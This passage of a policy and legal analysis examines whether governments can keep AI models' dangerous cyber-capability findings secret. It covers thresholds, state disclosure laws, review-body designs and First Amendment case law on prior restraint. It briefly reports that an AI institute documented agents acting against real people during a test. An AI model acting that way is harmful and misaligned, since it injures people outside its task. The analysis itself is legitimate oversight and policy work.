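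So officials seem to have started treating at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework. The public learned that the designation was in use from the index, which lists withheld documents. As far as Bot Mutiny reports, neither the letter nor the index shows which models the framework covers.

The government withheld the framework and the messages partly under the exemption for classified records, stating that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This is hard to reconcile with the August comment that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classification lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document, and a senior official must direct the decision or take part in it. It is not publicly known whether anyone did this. The government also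 cited a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberations. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims by early December.

### OpenAI's announcement about Astra

OpenAI made a similar finding public on 1 September, the day Protect Democracy sued. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that framework publicly describes the level. Roughly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

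Readers therefore knew what the threshold was and that Astra had crossed it. They also knew that OpenAI had responded by limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. UK AISI's later reports supplied some independent evidence. An attacker could not learn from any of this how to repeat the result.

OpenAI also submitted Astra for federal review, but the government's finding is still unknown. If the hypothetical rule used OpenAI's threshold, B could have started work on its safeguards on 1 September, but if it used the NSA's, B might still be waiting to learn whether it had any duty.

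A company's announcement is a weak basis for a rule that binds its competitors. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged its own model against it and chose the consequences. Calling a product critically dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Someone independent would need to check the result before a competitor had to give up sales.

### What state law would still make A publish

State law could require A to disclose a finding that federal officials wanted to keep secret. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and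 the results.

The Act lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose A is large enough for the Act to apply and wants to release its model. If the NSA has classified only its own result of 21 out of 50, A must still summarise its own assessment. A could leave out the elicitation method on grounds of public safety, but it would find it harder to justify leaving out the fact that its model crossed a threshold, since OpenAI has published the same kind of fact.

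If a secrecy order or a restricted-data law covered A's own finding, A could remove the result to comply with federal law. Its published framework would still show the threshold. The new report would still show that A had assessed the model and whether outsiders had helped, and it would normally note that A had removed something for national security. Anyone who compared it with A's earlier reports, which had no such note, could guess what had happened. Federal officials might therefore want the note removed as well, and the Act's wording could be read to allow that. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so A could stay silent about the result but could not tell customers that the model was below the threshold.

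Even without federal secrecy, California would not have told B about the finding in time for a collective trigger. A has to publish its report only when it releases the model, and it has postponed the release. Until then, the state's emergency services office receives periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and those summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

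New York's RAISE Act would leave a similar gap. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it did not yet apply in December 2026. As amended, it closely follows California's law and allows redactions on similar grounds. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. But a successful attack on a simulated network would not normally count as an incident in either state, because nobody was harmed and the model did what its testers asked.

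### The case for a secret trigger

Developers can work around a threshold they know. De Mooy concedes this about thresholds based on the computing power used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. A developer can keep its training just below the line, and better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. Further training can also add a dangerous ability without using enough computing power to cross the line.

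A threshold based on capability is harder to avoid, but if A knew the threshold was 10 successes out of 50, it could still stop improving its elicitation method once the model reached nine. If the threshold were secret, A's testers would not know when to stop, which is an advantage when a company tests its own model. That advantage mostly disappears if the government runs the test and keeps the questions secret, because A then gains little from knowing the threshold.

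Defenders of a secret trigger can also argue that a rule needs enforcement more than publicity. American bank supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, which the bank may not publish, and can demand changes based on it. But the supervisors have legal powers to inspect the bank, and its managers see their own rating and can appeal against it. Banking law also sets public capital levels at which supervisors must step in. By contrast, A can refuse to lend the NSA its next model, and the agency does not have to tell A its result.

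Enforcement by cleared officials makes most sense for models that a company never releases. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect the views of staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the June order. O'Brien wants the benchmarking to include models that companies use only internally, where the most capable ones often run first. Customers and outside researchers cannot examine such a model, so any rule about it depends on officials with access. Rosen adds that the government will have to balance secrecy against transparency and congressional oversight if it wants people to trust the designations.

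A secret finding could trigger a safety rule for a handful of large companies if the law let officials inspect them and let each company see the findings about its own models. This could not work for open-weight developers whose contributors live in many countries, because officials would have no practical way to instruct all the contributors without making the instructions public.

### Three ways to combine secrecy with a trigger

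The table shows who would know each of the four things under three possible designs. The entries for the third design apply if secrecy ends after 90 days.

| What people need to know | Public notice with secret grounds | Cleared review body | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Everyone | Reviewers and officials | Everyone after 90 days |
| That a model crossed it | Everyone | Reviewers, officials and developers under orders | Everyone after 90 days |
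| Evidence | Officials | Reviewers and officials | Everyone after 90 days, except unrepaired flaws |
| Compliance | Everyone | Reviewers and officials | Everyone after 90 days |

Officials could give public notice while keeping the grounds secret. They would announce that a model had crossed the threshold of 10 out of 50 and that every developer's 30 days had begun, without having to name A. B could prepare, and anyone could see that the rule had been triggered. Members of Congress requested this format in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), where they asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary.

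The weakness is that B must act on evidence it cannot examine. De Mooy suggests giving an affected developer a written explanation with narrow redactions, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority. A US federal appeals court required something similar in *Ralls v. CFIUS* in 2014. It held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the order, but had no right to see the classified evidence. For A's finding, the classified evidence might include the elicitation method, which B would most want to check.

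**A cleared review body.** A small panel of technical experts could examine that evidence for B, and even repeat the test. O'Brien recommends a reserve of experts who already hold clearances to help the government in emergencies, and the panel could draw on such a reserve. The panel should hear from both sides. The court that approves intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, but since 2015 Congress has let it call on cleared outside lawyers to argue against the government's position. B would need a similar cleared advocate.

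The panel's independence would matter a great deal, because nobody else could check its work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes fears that the White House could alter or mute the findings of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Fixed terms would partly protect the panel's members from similar pressure. If the panel worked entirely in secret, A would still have to guess whether B had complied, so the panel should at least publish its decisions.

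Under **automatic expiry**, the finding becomes public after 90 days unless an official justifies an extension. Given the lags UK AISI measured, open-weight developers would learn of A's finding one to four months before they reached the same capability, which would give them some time to add safeguards. A competitor as close to A as OpenAI was to Anthropic in April would learn of it too late.

Expiry would do more for accountability, because everyone could eventually see whether officials had acted on A's result or ignored it. The time limit should run from the day of the test, or officials could keep a result secret by never declaring it a finding. They might also miss the deadline. De Mooy proposes that an inspector general or Congress should be notified of a failure to report, and that repeated failures should send the whole scheme back to Congress for a decision.

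Congress could use all three together. Officials would publish the notice at once, the panel would hear objections within a few weeks, and the evidence would become public after 90 days, except for any exploit of a flaw that hasn't been fixed. B would still have to stop selling its model or add safeguards before it knew whether its objection had succeeded, so Congress would also have to decide who pays for B's lost sales if the panel finds that A's test was wrong.

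## Whether American courts would uphold classification of private findings

If officials ordered Developer A to keep its own score of 19 out of 50 secret, A could argue in court that they had no authority to issue the order. It could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. Either argument would be enough to win. If Congress passed a law clearly authorizing such orders, A would lose the argument about authority but could still win the one about speech.

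### Who could order A to keep its finding secret

The 2009 order on classification does not apply to A's score, because the government does not own or control it. The President could rewrite that order, but executive orders mainly direct the executive branch. An order can bind a private company only if it is based on an act of Congress or a power the Constitution gives the President.

The Constitution alone probably doesn't give the President enough power to classify private findings. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. No statute authorised this, and the administration lost in the Supreme Court in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, known as the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the executive has a duty to protect its own secrets through its own regulations,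 which supports the NSA's power to classify its result of 21, but he refused to stop the newspapers from publishing. Justice Byron White recalled that in 1917 Congress had removed a clause from the Espionage Act that would have let the President ban the publication of defence information in wartime. A judge asked to find a similar power in the Constitution would probably notice that Congress had once refused to grant it.

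Mark and Scher argue that existing statutes are not enough either, citing two recent Supreme Court decisions. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency. Officials who claimed power over private AI findings under an old, loosely worded law would therefore have to persuade a judge that Congress had clearly granted it.

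One candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in his 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher point out that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for national defence. It lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information. Officials might be able to use this last power to make A hand over its finding, but that would not stop A from publishing it. CAISI could not stop publication either, because its parent agency, NIST, sets voluntary standards and has no power to enforce them.

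The major questions argument is stronger against a scheme for the whole industry than against one order about one exploit, but even the single order needs a statute to authorize it. Export controls come closest, but they normally exempt published information, and the government had setbacks in court in the 1990s when it tried to apply them to published code.

So Congress would have to legislate. Mark and Scher do not think the law must spell out every policy, as long as it makes clear that the agency may classify private research. They also want Congress to let the agency skip the usual rulemaking procedure. A significant rule can go through 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. Defining a new class of secret findings could therefore take seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and UK AISI's estimates suggest that open models might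 have the capability by then.

### The Pentagon Papers test

An order that forbids speech before it takes place is a prior restraint. American courts distrust such orders more than punishment afterwards, partly because the public never hears the speech and can't judge whether the censor was right. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing prior restraints as the chief purpose of the guarantee of a free press. It allowed narrow exceptions, such as orders against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

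In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its joint opinion, only a few paragraphs long, held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. The famous test comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, in which he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher quote this as the Court's standard, but only Stewart and White signed it.

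Three other justices set standards at least as strict. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a ship at sea. A majority therefore required at least as much as Stewart did, though White left open whether a carefully limited statute would make a difference.

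The test is very hard to meet. Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, and White was confident that publishing them would do substantial damage, yet both voted for the newspapers. The standard for classifying a document is much lower, so the NSA could properly classify its own result and still fail to persuade a judge to stop A from disclosing a similar one.

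White also warned that newspapers could still face prosecution after they published. Congress could likewise try making it a crime to publish AI findings, without giving anyone the power to prevent publication. A would have a good defence for most of its finding. The Supreme Court has held that the government generally may not punish people for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information of public importance unless the need is of the highest order, and A got its result by testing its own model.

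### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the injunction as one of the few of its kind in American history.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used published material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued on 8 March.

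In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the two sides disputed how much of a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb was already public. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion, the government admitted that some of the information was public but said Morland, who wrote the article, was the first to put certain concepts together. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the article's design. But according to an affidavit from the magazine's side, quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents.

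Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering it away from dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe a cherished right but could later be corrected, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He offered the two sides a panel of mediators drawn from weapons science and the media, and when they did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction.

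The injunction also limited what the editor, Erwin Knoll, could say about the article. He told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) in June that he could not discuss its specific contents, or confirm or deny what others had published, which made it difficult to explain to the public what the case was about. When the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter into public libraries, Knoll could not have told readers whether the reporter had found the right material.

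In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that revealed the main ideas. The government dropped its case, and no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

The case shows that one federal judge was willing to block a publication that a writer had put together from unclassified sources, and that he thought the Atomic Energy Act allowed this. The injunction protected the secret for about six months. The decision was preliminary, based on written statements and argument without a trial, and it does not bind other courts. Whether the born-secret rule is constitutional remains unsettled, and the case offers even less guidance on a similar rule for AI.

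Warren's reasoning can also be challenged. He found that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, but his evidence showed only that the article could help some country move faster on a project that would take years. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan had rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture". Warren called the existence of a statute the most vital difference from that case, but also said he would have issued the injunction without one.

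Zhang and Henderson also notice that once Warren found the information potentially harmful, he seems to have assumed the magazine had the "reason to believe" in harm that the Act requires. If another judge read an AI law the same way, the government would hardly need to prove anything about what A knew.

### When code counts as speech

Nobody doubted that Morland's article was speech, but A's exploit is a computer program, and judges have disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects programs.

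As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any form, which at first included his academic paper. He sued in *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him in the same case, by then called *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that source code did not lose its First Amendment protection because a computer could also be made to run it.

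The majority then found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked three safeguards that the Supreme Court requires:

- a short, fixed time limit on any restraint;
- prompt review by a court;
- a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case.

For example, the rules gave officials 90 days to decide on an application but let them refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A secrecy-order law for AI would probably fail the same test if it copied the Invention Secrecy Act's open-ended renewals and lack of court review.

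The Ninth Circuit majority stressed that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge compared encryption code to a tool, because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it. Less than five months after the ruling, an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) sent the case to a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is no longer precedent even in the Ninth Circuit. The government later relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never decided the question.

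Two rulings from other appeals courts carry more weight today, and Mark and Scher cite both. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an injunction that stopped a website from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but saw the injunction as aimed at the program's function. *Corley* is probably the government's best precedent for an order against A's exploit.

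### Mark and Scher's argument, step by step

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 about classifying AI research, but their argument also fits test results:

1. The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research as well, though perhaps less strongly.
2. Marking private research secret achieves little unless the government can stop people from publishing it.
3. An order that stops publication is a prior restraint like the one in the Pentagon Papers case.
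4. The government must therefore show direct, immediate and irreparable damage.
5. That takes hard evidence, which the government had for nuclear weapons but nobody yet had for AI.
6. A classification law must therefore include provisions that can justify such a restraint.

The first step probably holds for A's finding. The government might call A's report commercial speech, which gets less protection, but a technical report on a danger is not much like an advertisement. The second step is too strong, because the threat of prosecution would keep many companies quiet even without an injunction.

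Events have affected the fifth step most. By 1979 the world had seen hydrogen bombs explode, whereas in 2025 a judge could reasonably have regarded serious harm from AI as conjecture. At the end of 2026 the government would have more evidence to show a judge, including the Mythos exercise on its own systems, UK AISI's December results and the institute's report on AI agents that acted against real people during a test.

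This evidence shows that the models can be dangerous, but to stop A from publishing, the government has to show that *publication* would do the damage. Mythos found vulnerabilities in government systems without relying on published test results. If a rival could reach the same capability within a few months without A's report, it is hard to say that the report would "surely" cause whatever the rival's model did.

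A working exploit makes a better case. In one respect that case is stronger than the one against Morland, because a country would have needed years to turn his article into a weapon, while an attacker could run A's exploit the same day. It is weaker on the scale and permanence of the harm. Companies can often restore their systems after an attack, although hospital patients may die in the meantime.

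The government might look for an easier test. Mark and Scher defend licensing for AI models by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful methods of resolving conflict. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The precedent seems helpful for licensing, but it is less useful against a published report, because the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups.

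### The six parts of A's finding in court

The table runs from the part a court would be most likely to restrain to the part it would be least likely to.

| Part | The government's best argument | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous output | Anyone could attack the unrepaired software at once | The order should end when users have installed the repair |
| Elicitation method | Attackers with a similar model could skip three weeks of work | Others may think of it themselves, and outside testers need it |
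| Test questions | Someone could use them to train a model for attacks | Similar exercises are already public |
| Score | It could correct a rival's belief that its own model is harmless | The rival would still have to do the work |
| Threshold | A developer could stop its tests just below the line | Companies already publish their thresholds |
| Bare fact | Attackers would learn that the attack is possible | OpenAI announced much the same about Astra |

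A judge might well restrain the exploit for a few weeks, if a statute authorised the order and A could still warn the software's maker. The exploit is a program, which would help the government because a judge who followed *Corley* could apply a more lenient test. But A could also describe the flaw in plain English, and a capable model might turn that description into a working attack. An order covering only code would then protect very little, but extending it to the description would restrain ordinary speech.

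Judges would disagree about the elicitation method. One who reasoned like Warren would see that the method saves others from dead ends and might block its publication. Brennan would have required proof that publishing it would immediately cause an attack. A's opponents could hardly prove this, since anyone using the method would still need a suitable model and weeks of training.

Even Warren's reasoning favours A on the bare fact that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. He allowed the deletions partly because he saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The public would find it much harder to debate AI policy without knowing that a threshold had been crossed.

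### Companies that have agreed to secrecy

The government has a much stronger case against someone who has promised secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still made him give up his profits because he had broken the agreement. In an earlier case, an appeals court enforced a similar agreement against another former officer, Victor Marchetti, but allowed the CIA to censor only classified information that the government had not officially disclosed.

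So if a manager at A accepts a clearance and the NSA tells her about its better elicitation method, the government can probably stop her from publishing it. Her promise covers what she learned from the NSA, but not A's own score of 19, which A had before the briefing. If A's uncleared engineers later discover the NSA's method independently, A would be wise to have dated records showing how they did it.

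A company could also promise to keep its own findings secret. Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure terms when developers lend models to the government, and a company might agree not to publish its own tests of a model it submits. A court would probably enforce a clear promise like this if the company had made it freely. The company could argue that it had no real choice, because refusing would have delayed its product. That argument would be stronger if critics are right that the scheme is a de facto licence. The government has withheld the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has made such a promise.

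A university group that downloads an open model and tests it has no clearance or government contract and has not promised secrecy, and its members want to publish. A secrecy law would be hardest to defend in court when applied to such a group, although the group's exploit could be just as dangerous as A's.

Neither Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework nor Legion's over Anthropic's models tests such a law, and a direct test may take some time. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. Companies may also avoid court because they want government contracts or quick approval for their next model. Academics have been more willing to fight. Davida publicly fought his secrecy order in 1978, and Bernstein later went to court to publish a program he had developed as a student.
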